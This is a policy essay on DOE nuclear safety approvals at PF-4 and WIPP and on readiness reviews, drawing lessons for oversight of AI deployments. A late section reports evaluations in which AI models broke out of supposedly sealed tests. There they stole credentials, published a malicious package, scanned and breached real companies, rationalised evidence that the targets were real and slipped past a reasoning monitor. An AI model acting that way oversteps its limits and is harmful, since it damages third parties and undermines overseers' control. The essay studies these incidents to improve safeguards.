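PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, is the only DOE building that can process large amounts of plutonium in many forms. Workers there make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and heat sources that power spacecraft. Federal officials approved its safety basis in 2008 even though one calculated accident dose was far above the 25-rem evaluation guideline. In 2013 the lab's director halted work there because staff were not reliably following the limits that prevent a chain reaction. In 2014 a drum of Los Alamos waste burst inside the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in southern New Mexico that also had an approved safety basis.

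### A dose a hundred times the guideline

PF-4 operated for more than a decade under a safety analysis from 1996. Part 830 required a new one, which took the contractors and their federal overseers six years. NNSA's Los Alamos Site Office, as the field office was then called, approved it in December 2008.

The office's safety evaluation report described 20 postulated accidents that could approach or exceed 25 rem at the site boundary without controls. Controls brought the calculated dose below the guideline for 19 of them. In the other, an earthquake starts a fire that spreads across the main floor, and the calculated dose was more than 2,000 rem even with the controls.

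DOE's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2009-2* (2010) explains the approval. The site office expected such an earthquake less than once in a thousand years and knew that improvements were planned. It judged that the benefits of the new safety basis outweighed the risk from this one scenario. It also set conditions, one of which gave the contractor three years to brace the stands under selected gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The office and the contractor later concluded that they could not meet that deadline.

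The Safety Board objected in its *Recommendation 2009-2 to the Secretary of Energy* (DNFSB, 2009) because the site office had relied on upgrades that would take years to finish and that the Board thought would be inadequate anyway. Even inside a braced glovebox, a furnace could topple and start a fire, and there were other ignition sources outside the gloveboxes. Until the upgrades were done, the contractor could count only on the building's shell for protection. The Board urged DOE to reduce the danger immediately, for instance by limiting the plutonium in vulnerable places. For the longer term, it suggested a ventilation system that would keep drawing air through filters after an earthquake.

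DOE accepted the recommendation in February 2010. By then the contractor had recalculated the dose at 189 rem, about a fifteenth of the earlier figure. That figure, the most alarming result of the 2008 analysis, was based on the equivalent of five metric tons of molten plutonium, nearly 100 times as much as PF-4 could melt at once. The assumption erred on the side of caution and may have been a deliberate simplification, but the site office had relied on that analysis to approve operations.

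The new figure was still more than seven times the guideline. Melting plutonium, milling heat-source plutonium into powder and heating plutonium solutions involved only 11 percent of the plutonium but accounted for 85 percent of the dose. Stopping these processes would have brought the dose close to 25 rem. DOE refused to stop them because they were important to national security and the accident was unlikely. It removed more than 11 tons of combustible material from the building and planned other improvements. The Board found the plan deficient in several respects, according to its chairman (Winokur 2010). The Board accepted the plan that December, after NNSA promised to document and compare the alternatives before choosing a long-term approach.

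### Who may accept a risk above the guideline

The Board also thought DOE's rules had allowed the approval too easily. In *Recommendation 2010-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (DNFSB, 2010), it called the PF-4 decision a significant departure from the accepted method and asked DOE to affirm that controls must keep doses from approaching 25 rem. It also asked DOE to make the standard for writing safety analyses part of the regulation and to specify who could accept a risk above the guideline. It wanted that official to be senior enough to control the money for upgrades and decide whether the work was important enough to continue.

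DOE agreed to clarify who could approve what, but it would not commit to putting the standard into the regulation and rejected numerical criteria for accepting risk. New facilities would have to meet the 25-rem guideline, while the few existing ones above it could rely on other protective measures. DNFSB (2011) treated this reply as a partial rejection and reaffirmed the recommendation. The energy secretary did not change his position in the final decision, DOE (2011), but promised to revise the standards for writing and reviewing safety analyses.

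Those revisions produced the current requirement that a headquarters official personally approve any exception. The Board closed the recommendation in September 2016 and described the new standards as significantly improved (DNFSB 2016). Two facilities still had calculated doses above the guideline.

### Below the guideline on paper

Meanwhile, a new study of the earthquake hazard at PF-4 had predicted stronger shaking, and engineers found that part of the building could collapse. NNSA put the dose from a collapse and fire at 2,100 rem and estimated that this would happen once in 5,000 years. NNSA approved a temporary justification for continued operation, restricted work in the most vulnerable areas and had the roof strengthened. By October 2011 the calculated dose was 143 rem.

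In NNSA (2012), Donald Cook, the official responsible, defended the decision to keep operating. The 2,100-rem figure combined many pessimistic assumptions, and using middle values for some of them reduced it to 17 rem. After a collapse, the average person living within 10 miles would receive about 4 rem, which would raise their lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 21 percent to about 21.25 percent.

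Cook's letter assumed that about 20,000 people lived within that distance, so the same figures imply roughly 50 extra cancer deaths if the accident happened. Spread over 5,000 years, that averages one death a century. This is a strong argument against an emergency shutdown but a poor one for delaying repairs, because the yearly risk would look just as small in every later year. NNSA was also defending PF-4 with a calculation of probability and harm, although DOE had just refused to adopt numerical risk criteria for such decisions.

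In October 2011 the site office approved a new safety basis with a dose of 23 rem, just under the guideline. DNFSB (2012) reviewed the calculation and concluded that the dose was above 100 rem. The Board's staff disputed two inputs in particular:

- **Leakage from the building.** The contractor's model of a combined spill and fire showed 18 percent of the airborne material escaping. The contractor used that value for the fire but only 5 percent for the spill. Using 18 percent for both would raise the total dose by about 80 percent.
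- **Particles small enough to inhale.** The contractor counted only 30 percent of the milled heat-source powder as respirable in a spill and 10 percent in a fire, arguing that fine particles clump together. The staff replied that this plutonium keeps itself hot and dry, which discourages clumping. Counting all of it would multiply the dose by 3.3.

The contractor had also assumed that plasterboard walls would survive the earthquake, though nobody had shown this. At least two supporting calculations had not gone through the independent review that the laboratory's procedures required. A result only 2 rem below the guideline deserved an especially careful federal check, but the site office approved the safety basis with these faults in it. The Board asked NNSA how it would avoid approving deficient safety bases in future.

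| Date and source of the figure | Accident after the earthquake | Dose at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008, approved safety basis | Fire across the main floor | More than 2,000 rem |
| December 2009, contractor's update | Same fire, with more realistic amounts of material | 189 rem |
| June 2011, temporary justification | Fire and partial collapse | 2,100 rem |
| October 2011, after roof repairs | Spill and fire without collapse | 143 rem |
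| October 2011, approved safety basis | Spill and fires in individual rooms | 23 rem |
| June 2012, Safety Board | Same accident, with the two inputs changed | More than 100 rem |
| April 2024, contractor's draft | Fire limited by sprinklers and other controls | About 7 rem |

*Calculated doses for PF-4. Some of the changes came from physical repairs and others only from new assumptions.*

### Replacing a ventilation upgrade with a calculation

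DOE's long-term plan was a ventilation system that could survive the earthquake. Funding was uncertain from the start. At a 2011 meeting with the Board, Cook said he could not "make a commitment to what Congress will appropriate" (Santa Fe Reporter, 2011). The Board's chairman later gave a timetable extending to 2020 for the ventilation and fire upgrades, according to POGO's *Nuclear Weapons Lab Underestimates Risk of Radiation Leak, Study Finds*. The Board closed its earthquake recommendation in January 2017, after major improvements to the structure but before those upgrades were finished. DOE reaffirmed the ventilation plan in 2020 but abandoned it in March 2022, saying it would need far more extensive upgrades than planned.

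The building itself must now hold in most of the smoke from a fire. In October 2025 Summers sent the energy secretary a staff review of the contractor's draft safety analysis. The draft credited sprinklers and other controls with lowering the dose from 257 rem to about 7 rem. Between 1.6 and 6.7 percent of the airborne material would escape from the first floor, depending on where the fire started. At a similar plutonium facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two stages of filters are expected to let through only two millionths of the airborne material.

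The Livermore figure depends mainly on how well the filters and fans work. For PF-4, analysts must estimate what burns, when the sprinklers start and how smoke moves through the building. They calculated the leakage for a single layout of open doors and standing walls. They tested the airflow software against measurements on a simple cube and found differences of up to about 10 percent in some areas, but did not calculate how errors would accumulate from one model to the next. The draft also did not include a binding limit on combustible material in the laboratory rooms, although the whole calculation depended on it.

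The laboratory had reasonable answers to some of this. Its analysts said the strategy would work even with three times the expected fuel, and extra calculations suggested that the layout they had chosen for the analysis gave worse results than the alternatives the staff had raised. The reviewers accepted that the controls as a whole were adequate, a milder conclusion than the Board's in 2012, but they still thought it was hard to guarantee that the result was pessimistic. Several physical upgrades were also late. After an earthquake, workers would have to close outdoor valves by hand so that broken pipes at other buildings did not cut off water to PF-4's sprinklers.

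NNSA's field office approved the new safety basis in February 2026, with conditions mostly about fire protection, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). The contractor is introducing it in three phases over about a year, according to DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 24, 2026* (2026). It started early with a change that lowers the earthquake requirements for most gloveboxes, though not for those that protect the public in the main accident scenarios. The field office has also approved an earthquake study that replaces the one from 2009. In May the contractor had not yet added the study's results to the safety basis documents, according to DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 22, 2026* (2026), so the calculated dose may change again.

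NNSA plans to repackage large amounts of heat-source plutonium at PF-4, but DNFSB (2025) noted that existing controls could not mitigate the potentially significant dose to the public beyond the site. Because the reform that followed the 2008 approval had moved the decision to a more senior official, DOE headquarters had to accept the risk, and it required closer checks on combustible material during the work. DOE can still choose to operate before it has adequate controls.

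### The truck fire and the ruptured drum

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant buries plutonium-contaminated waste in salt beds about 650 meters underground. DOE's Carlsbad Field Office had approved the safety basis prepared by the contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership. On 5 February 2014, a 29-year-old salt-hauling truck caught fire underground. All 86 people in the mine got out, and six went to hospital for smoke inhalation.

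DOE's accident investigation board concluded that the fire probably started when hydraulic fluid or diesel fuel touched a hot part of the truck's engine system. Flammable residue had built up on the truck, and the contractor had disabled the onboard automatic fire suppression system. The contractor maintained salt-hauling vehicles less carefully than those that carried waste, although smoke from either could endanger everyone underground. Earlier inspections by DOE and the Safety Board had found weaknesses in fire protection, maintenance and emergency management, and the field office had let many of them persist.

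Nine days later, shortly after 11 p.m., a radiation monitor in the mine sounded an alarm. The ventilation system switched to its filters, but some contaminated air leaked past them through dampers and reached the surface. Nobody was underground, but managers did not tell workers on the surface to shelter until the next morning. Tests later found low-level internal contamination in 22 workers. Very little radioactive material escaped the site.

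The source was a drum of nitrate salts, left over from plutonium processing, that Los Alamos had packed in December 2013. Laboratory specialists had called for an inorganic absorbent, but the packing procedure specified an organic one, so workers added wheat-based cat litter. The nitrates and the litter reacted, heated up and burst the drum. The building where workers packed the drum had its own approved safety basis, and officials had certified the drum for disposal. The repository's staff had no practical way to recognize the danger from outside a sealed drum.

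The investigators reported on the release in 2014 and on the drum in 2015. They blamed the drum's failure on the Los Alamos contractor, which had not properly followed its waste permit or controlled changes to its procedures. In the 2014 report, they criticized the repository's safety basis. Over several revisions, the repository's contractor had made the accident analysis less cautious and weakened the operating requirements based on it. The field office had approved those revisions, and the investigators called for an independent assessment of how it reviewed safety bases.

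A stricter review in Carlsbad would probably not have caught the cat litter, but it could have required ventilation that stayed leak-tight when a drum failed for any reason, which would have kept most of the contamination underground.

The repository accepted no waste for almost three years. DOE first estimated the recovery at $242 million, and GAO later found it cost about $64 million more. DOE also agreed to fund roughly $74 million of projects in New Mexico to settle the state's claims, and withheld about 90 percent of the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year. The replacement ventilation system entered service on 12 July 2025, according to DOE's *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). Some of the nitrate waste from Los Alamos was still in temporary storage in Texas that year.

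### The 2013 halt at PF-4

A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation, which can kill people nearby. It can happen when too much plutonium comes together, or when water or another surrounding material slows the neutrons. PF-4's approved safety basis required a program to prevent such accidents. Specialists calculated how much plutonium each work area could safely hold, and staff were supposed to write those limits into procedures and post them where people worked.

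In August 2011, technicians placed eight plutonium rods close together for a photograph, violating safety limits. No chain reaction followed. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the episode in 2017, reported that most of the laboratory's criticality specialists left afterward. Too few remained to review the facility's many operations.

On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, who worked for the contractor, paused PF-4's main operations. NNSA had not withdrawn its approval. The next month the Safety Board sent NNSA a staff report describing procedures that omitted criticality limits, workers who did not consult written procedures during a job, and safety evaluations that did not cover every credible mishap. Federal and contractor assessments had found weaknesses in the criticality safety program for years.

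Some operations did not resume until 2016. The Center for Public Integrity cited an official estimate that the shutdown cost $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. If that rate held for a year, the total would be almost $500 million, far more than the cost of keeping a full team of criticality specialists.

The program has improved since then. In 2025 the Board judged that criticality safety at Los Alamos and two other sites was well established and effective, though contractors still had trouble keeping staff. Smaller lapses continue, and in early 2026 workers exceeded a glovebox's posted limit by delivering two containers to it at once, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026). Indicator lights and a communication system were out of order, so staff had been using runners to carry messages. The laboratory gave the event its lowest severity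 rating because the amount of material stayed within what the specialists had analyzed.

### Old buildings and old safety analyses

GAO's 2008 review found that 31 of 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities lacked a safety basis that met the 2001 rule. DOE's central safety office did not know this. More than a third of the most commonly reported types of safety violation had not become less frequent in three years, even though reducing them was one of the office's priorities.

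An up-to-date safety basis may also describe equipment that no longer works as designed. In *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), the Safety Board warned that contractors were updating the safety bases of old facilities without making sure that the safety systems in them were still reliable. DOE did not require regular checks of some passive features, such as fire walls. Two uranium buildings at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee were more than 50 years old, and DOE intended to use them for decades more. Across the department, the cost of postponed maintenance on operating facilities had grown 25 percent in four years, to $5.9 billion.

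The Board was also responding to changes DOE had proposed to Part 830 in 2018, one of which would have ended the requirement for DOE to approve annual updates to safety analyses. The Board agreed that the annual process often worked badly, with repeated rounds of review and known faults left for the next year's update, but it wanted DOE to find the causes before removing the requirement. Without regular approval, many small changes could add up to a risk that no federal official had considered as a whole. The amended rule still requires contractors to submit their updates for approval.

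By the end of fiscal 2024, DOE had delivered everything it had promised on aging facilities, although a planned workshop with the Board on the subject was on hold a year later. DOE has been less willing to update old safety analyses to its 2014 standard, which contains many of the improvements that followed the PF-4 dispute. It told the Board in 2025 that it had no department-wide schedule for these updates and that each approval authority would decide case by case. PF-4's update was not finished until 2026.

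### Faults that reviewers caught

The approval process at PF-4 also helped. Controls identified in the new analysis brought 19 of the 20 worst scenarios below the dose guideline. The dose for the remaining scenario was in a document that the Safety Board could read and challenge. Without the requirement for a written analysis, the earthquake problem might have remained a concern known only to engineers.

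DOE's periodic reassessment of natural hazards led engineers to discover that PF-4 could collapse, and prompted the roof repairs within months. This is the clearest success in the PF-4 record, because the review led the contractor to make a physical change before the hazard occurred.

Questions about safety stopped Hanford's Pretreatment Facility, which was meant to prepare radioactive tank waste for conversion into glass, before it opened. In 2011, DOE acknowledged that mixing tests had undermined its strategy for preventing a chain reaction in the plant's vessels, because it could not sufficiently verify the strategy's assumptions. The Safety Board pressed for large-scale tests, and in 2012 DOE halted much of the construction over this and other technical problems, including possible hydrogen explosions. The facility has never operated. The delay has been very expensive, but these faults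 would have been harder to correct after radioactive waste had entered the vessels.

Reviewers have also improved safety bases without stopping work. At Pantex, the Safety Board found that some accident scenarios in approved analyses lacked adequate controls. It closed the matter in January 2025 after NNSA showed improvements in the hazard analysis for one weapon, the B61 bomb. During the latest PF-4 review, NNSA's field office adopted almost half of the Board staff's comments as its own, and the laboratory began installing emergency lights that would survive an earthquake. Better lighting helps workers leave faster, so less smoke escapes through the doors.

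### What this record can show

These cases cannot show how much approval reduces accidents. DOE has no similar group of hazardous facilities that operate without approval. Comparing accidents before and after the 2001 rule would not isolate its effect, because contractors' equipment, training and oversight changed during the same decades, and particularly because many sites already had safety analyses under DOE's orders.

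Severe accidents are also too rare to test whether an approval was sound. If an earthquake has a 1-in-2,000 chance of happening each year, the chance that it would happen in the 18 years since the 2008 approval is less than 1 percent. The absence of such a disaster at PF-4 therefore doesn't show whether the dose from one would be 7 rem or 700.

The public record exaggerates failure in some ways. Investigators write long reports about accidents, while a reviewer who persuades a contractor to add a sprinkler may leave only a comment in an internal file, and DOE doesn't have to count the submissions it returns. The record can also exaggerate success, because an error in an approved analysis won't appear in it until somebody checks the analysis or an accident happens.

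The record is better evidence about how approval fails. The office that gave the approval did not force action on the problem in any of the three main cases. It knew about the 2008 earthquake dose and accepted it, and the Safety Board forced action. The contractor's director stopped work in 2013, and accidents exposed the weaknesses at the repository. A program with only one federal approver, and no outside body able to read the documents, would probably have found these faults later.

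### Which failures an AI sign-off would share

The PF-4 site office approved a weak analysis in 2011, and federal reviewers of AI safety cases would be at least as likely to do the same. A safety case for a model has more uncertain inputs than an analysis of a plutonium fire, so a contractor has more ways to arrive at a result just inside the limit. Reviewers should look hardest at a case that barely passes, or whose result improves greatly without any change to the model or its safeguards.

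An AI contractor might ask to deploy a model now and add better monitoring later, much as PF-4 kept operating on the promise of new ventilation. AI models have shorter lives than buildings, so an exception for one model might expire when that model is retired. But the contractor could argue that the next model is no worse than one the government has already accepted, and the exception would become the standard. To prevent this, the approval could end automatically if the promised safeguard is not working by a set date.

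The people who exceeded PF-4's limits had to remember them, find them in a procedure or read them on a sign. An AI project can build some limits into its computer systems, such as which staff may use a model or how many copies may run. It would still depend on people to follow other rules, including when to investigate an alert or stop an experiment. Inspectors would need to watch how people applied those rules and check that there were enough specialists to support that work.

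AI developers build on models, data and software from other organizations, which can bring in hazards from outside. A contractor may be as unable to see a flaw in them as the repository's staff were to see inside the drum. A supplier's certificate is useful only if the supplier followed the process the certificate describes. The program could test incoming models itself and inspect the methods that important suppliers used to make them. It should also limit the damage from a bad component that passes every check, as tighter ventilation would have done at the repository.

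The argument that justified operating PF-4 would be much weaker for AI. An earthquake strong enough to cause the calculated dose might not come for thousands of years, so DOE had time to make repairs. People start trying to defeat a public model's safeguards on the day of its release, so a federal official who approved the model before its main protection was finished could not count on a similar delay.

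## Checking readiness before startup

An approved safety basis describes how a facility should be, which may differ from how it is. In the plutonium workshop, the analysis might depend on fans that pull smoke through filters, a limit of 10 kilograms of metal, and staff who know what to do when a fan stops. Federal reviewers can judge from the documents whether those controls would be enough. Before work starts, someone also has to check that the fans run, that workers weigh and record the metal correctly, and that the night shift includes a person trained to respond.

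DOE calls this inspection a readiness review. The current rules are in DOE Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (2026), which the deputy secretary approved on 5 August 2026. It replaced DOE Order 425.1E, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), but the older order still applies to any site whose contract DOE has not yet changed.

### From the contractor's notice to the approval memorandum

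The contractor notifies DOE that it intends to start, normally at least 90 days before the review, and encloses a review plan. The plan sets the boundaries of the facility or activity, lists the equipment and safety programs to examine, and proposes demonstrations, interviews and drills. DOE aims to approve the plan within 30 days.

The plan must cover 14 core requirements or justify leaving any out. Twelve concern the contractor, including its operating procedures, maintenance, fire protection, emergency drills, training and prevention of accidental chain reactions. Under the nuclear safety requirement, the team checks that the safety basis has been approved and that the contractor has put the controls in place. In each area, the team also checks that there are enough qualified people, and it tests their knowledge by interviewing them and watching them work. The last two requirements are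 that DOE's field office has competent staff and adequate systems for overseeing the facility.

The contractor has to finish tasks such as training and system tests before the review begins, unless it has an approved temporary measure. For a federal review, the head of the field office chooses a team leader, who chooses the members. The team normally spends one week reading documents, one week on site and one week writing its report.

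A pre-start finding is a fault that the contractor must fix before work begins, such as a workshop fan that fails its test. A post-start finding is a longer-term weakness, such as a slow decline in record keeping, and the contractor may start work once it has an approved plan to correct the problem.

The team states in its final report whether the contractor and DOE have formally agreed on the requirements for safe operation, whether the contractor has implemented them, and whether it expects workers, the public and the environment to be adequately protected. Members who disagree can explain why in a minority opinion section. The startup approval authority decides whether to allow startup based on this report, and gives permission in an approval-to-proceed memorandum.

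### Who may approve a startup

The table compares the two orders for category 1 and 2 facilities on DOE sites. "Headquarters official" means the official in charge of the facility's program.

| Event | 2024 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| First startup of a reactor | Headquarters official, as for any new facility | Secretary of Energy or designee |
| First startup of a new non-reactor facility | Headquarters official | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
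| First startup after converting a facility to a new nuclear mission | Headquarters official | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
| Restart after a rise to category 1 or 2 | Headquarters official, or a designee for category 2 | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
| Restart after DOE ordered a shutdown for safety | DOE official of similar rank to the one who ordered it | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
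| Restart after a long shutdown | Headquarters official, or a designee for category 2, after more than 12 months | Senior contractor official, after more than 24 months |
| Restart after a modification | Headquarters official or designee, if the modification is "substantial" | Senior contractor official, if the modification is "major" |
| New activity in an existing facility after such a modification | Safety basis approval authority or an official of similar rank | Senior contractor official |
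| Startup or restart that DOE managers direct | DOE official of similar rank to the one who directed it | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
| All other cases | Headquarters official or designee, who may delegate to a senior contractor official | Senior contractor official |

The Secretary now decides whether a new reactor may start up, a decision previously made at a lower level. For other new facilities, the startup decision has moved down to the safety basis approval authority, often the head of the local field office. That official may now approve the safety basis, the plan for the federal readiness review and the startup. Under the 2024 order, a headquarters official made the startup decision and could notice a mistake by the field office.

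The larger change is that contractors now decide all unlisted cases by default, as well as restarts after long shutdowns and major modifications. Previously, they could approve some startups, but only if a federal official delegated the decision. These new powers apply only on DOE sites. Elsewhere, a headquarters official or designee approves every listed event except a first reactor startup, which the Secretary approves. This distinction matters mainly for private test reactors.

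Under section 830.207, a contractor still cannot operate a major modification until DOE has approved the safety basis in a safety evaluation report. The senior contractor official gives only the second permission, after checking that the modified facility matches what DOE approved. But if the approved safety basis has not changed during a long shutdown, the contractor can restart without a new federal decision about the facility.

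DOE has also lengthened the shutdown that triggers a review. The Department of Energy (2003) set it at six months for category 1 and twelve months for category 2. The 2024 order used twelve months for both and allowed up to eighteen with permission from headquarters. The new order doubles the standard period to 24 months. It also says an idle facility is not "shut down" if its safety equipment works, its staff are trained, its procedures and controls are current, and the contractor is managing any known gaps, but it names no one to confirm that these conditions hold.

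After the 2013 halt at PF-4, a category 2 facility, some operations stayed idle until 2016. Under the 2024 order, a federal official would have approved a restart after a shutdown that long, but under the new order the contractor could approve it unless DOE itself had ordered the shutdown or stepped in to direct the restart.

### Changes outside the table

The 14 core requirements are nearly the same in both orders, and the contractor must still resolve every pre-start finding before work begins. But the new order no longer requires a readiness review for category 3 facilities, which still need an approved safety basis. The Los Alamos laboratory building that moved into category 3 in 2023 went through several readiness reviews, none of which the new order would require.

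Facilities in categories 1 and 2 now usually get one review instead of two. Previously, the contractor's team normally reviewed the facility first and a federal team followed, partly to judge whether the contractor's review was good enough. When a contractor official is the startup approval authority, the contractor's team now does the only review. The safety basis approval authority must agree to the plan for that review, so DOE keeps some control over what the team examines.

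DOE used to write its own plan for a federal review, and the federal team added detailed criteria. The contractor now drafts the plan for DOE to approve, which saves federal staff time but lets the contractor propose which demonstrations the inspectors will see. The conflict-of-interest rule, which used to bar all members of a federal team from assessing work for which they were directly responsible, is also looser. The ban now covers only the team leader, and other members should avoid such assignments "to the maximum extent possible".

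The shift in approval power also changes who receives dissent. Under both orders, minority opinions in a contractor's review go to the startup approval authority. In 2024 that was a federal official unless one had delegated the decision to the contractor, but now it is more often the contractor official who is waiting to start. In those cases, the order does not require the contractor to send a federal official the objections of an engineer who thinks the company is moving too soon, though the engineer can still use other channels.

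### Should the contractor decide?

According to ExchangeMonitor, the order is one of about 58 directives in the August package, part of an initiative once called Project Velocity. The Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the package responds to more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, its auditors and the National Academies, and will free scientists from duplicated requirements while keeping strong protections. Berkeley Lab has published more about the change than any other laboratory. Its *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) says 34 of the directives are in the lab's contract and also denies that modernization weakens DOE's commitment.

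There are good reasons to let contractors approve some restarts. Having two teams check the same valves one after the other can waste weeks. The contractor's engineers know the equipment better than visitors who spend five days on site, and a well-kept facility does not become dangerous just because it has been idle for more than a year. Federal nuclear safety staff are also scarce, and those reviewing familiar restarts can't review new plants at the same time. A senior contractor official who signs personally may also take more care than one who expects a federal team to catch any mistakes.

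However, the official who approves the restart works for the company that earns its fee by operating. The repository contractor also knew its equipment well, yet it disabled a truck's fire suppression system. An outside review is most useful after long shutdowns and major modifications, because experienced staff leave, equipment deteriorates and old procedures stop matching the building. Edwin Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized DOE's separate directives for experimental reactors for leaving significant discretion to the companies building them. Order 425.1F is more specific than those directives, since it assigns each kind of startup to an official, but it also shifts discretion toward contractors.

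Counting the pre-start findings that federal teams made after the contractor's team had finished would help settle the argument. A low count would support DOE's view that the second review was duplication, but neither order requires DOE to keep this count. Without that evidence, contractor approval is easiest to defend for repeat restarts of a familiar process. It is hardest to defend for major modifications, where a federal official has approved a new design but does not have to check whether the contractor built it correctly.

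AI developers have some experience restarting their own work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the practice environments it uses for reinforcement learning for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. The company required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could be used in training again. An outside inspector would probably have taken longer to find so many faults. But some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training, and no outside inspector was there to question those dismissals.

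### Simulations with a live internet connection

In 2026 several Claude models attacked real organizations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did.

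Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
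- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

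A wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. By September it had changed its view, concluding in its alignment assessment that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of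 the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A developer therefore cannot count on the model to notice a badly configured test and stop.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared company name to a human oversight and says the faults are fixed. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations involving thousands of simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta models also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that the company gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the repairs and no criteria outsiders could use to check them. A readiness team would have had to ask for all three before closing a finding.

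### Which checks would have caught the fault

| Check before the test | How an inspector could do it | What it would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Try to reach an outside website from the test machine | The open connection in all four incidents |
| Agreed requirements | Compare the prompt with the evaluator's network settings | The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
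| A working task | Confirm that the simulated target is reachable | The difficulty that sent two of the models looking elsewhere |
| Names | Look up each fictional company and website that day | The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked |
| Monitoring | Stage a harmless attempt to leave the test and time the response | The lack of a live monitor able to stop the run |

The first check takes minutes and would have been enough to prevent these incidents, because the faulty connection could be found before the model took its first step. Reading the prompt would not have helped, because it wrongly described the test as isolated. Watching a sample of runs would have helped little. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an inspector who watched 100 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

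Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs live. It also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can turn out to be false. These are sensible readiness checks, but Anthropic wrote them, the testers agreed to them voluntarily, and no third party has to confirm that the testers follow them.

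A connection test would not have stopped the OpenAI models, which escaped through a previously unknown software flaw in an environment that was meant to be sealed. Finding such a flaw requires a deliberate attempt to break out. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. An isolation check also would not have helped in a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where clear limits and live monitoring mattered more because testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

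DOE's three-week review would be too slow to repeat before every AI test, especially when a tester has two or three days for the whole job. An AI program could instead approve the test facility, its staff and its automatic checks in a full review. Software could then rerun the isolation check before each test and block the test if the check fails. DOE similarly relies on recurring tests of safety equipment after a facility has started.

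### What to inspect before deploying a model

A readiness team for a deployment would start from the conditions in the approved safety case and look for each one in the running system. At a minimum, it would inspect the following:

- **The model itself.** Engineers can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights in service with that of the version the reviewers tested. They should also compare the model's standing instructions, tools and permissions, since a change in any of these can make the same weights more dangerous.
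- **Safeguards on every route.** Inspectors should send requests that the safeguards ought to block through the public product, the programming interface, cloud partners and staff tools. Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so internal routes need the same test.
- **Network access.** The team should try to reach forbidden systems from wherever the model runs, including machines that belong to suppliers.
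- **Monitoring.** Operators should replay past incidents and stage new ones at inconvenient hours. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the 2026 incidents, but a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning convinced it that the target was simulated.
- **Dismissed alerts.** A sample of the warnings that staff rejected would show whether they are overlooking real problems.
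- **Shutdown.** Staff should withdraw the model from a group of users and restore the previous version while inspectors time them. A written shutdown procedure does not prove that anyone can carry it out.
- **People.** Interviews should establish who may stop the model, whether that person is always reachable, and whether each shift has enough trained staff to investigate alerts.
- **The startup plan.** The developer should begin with few users and state in advance which results would allow expansion and which would require a retreat.
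- **The government's own staff.** As at DOE, the team should check that the federal office has enough qualified people to oversee the model after release.

A route to the model with no working monitor would be a pre-start finding and would delay the release. Incomplete training records for a few employees might be a post-start finding with a deadline. The program would also have to decide who approves the many later updates. Developers change models far more often than DOE contractors rebuild plants, and under a table like DOE's, most updates would fall under "all other cases", where the contractor decides.

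## Approving under a deadline: the test reactors of 2025 and 2026

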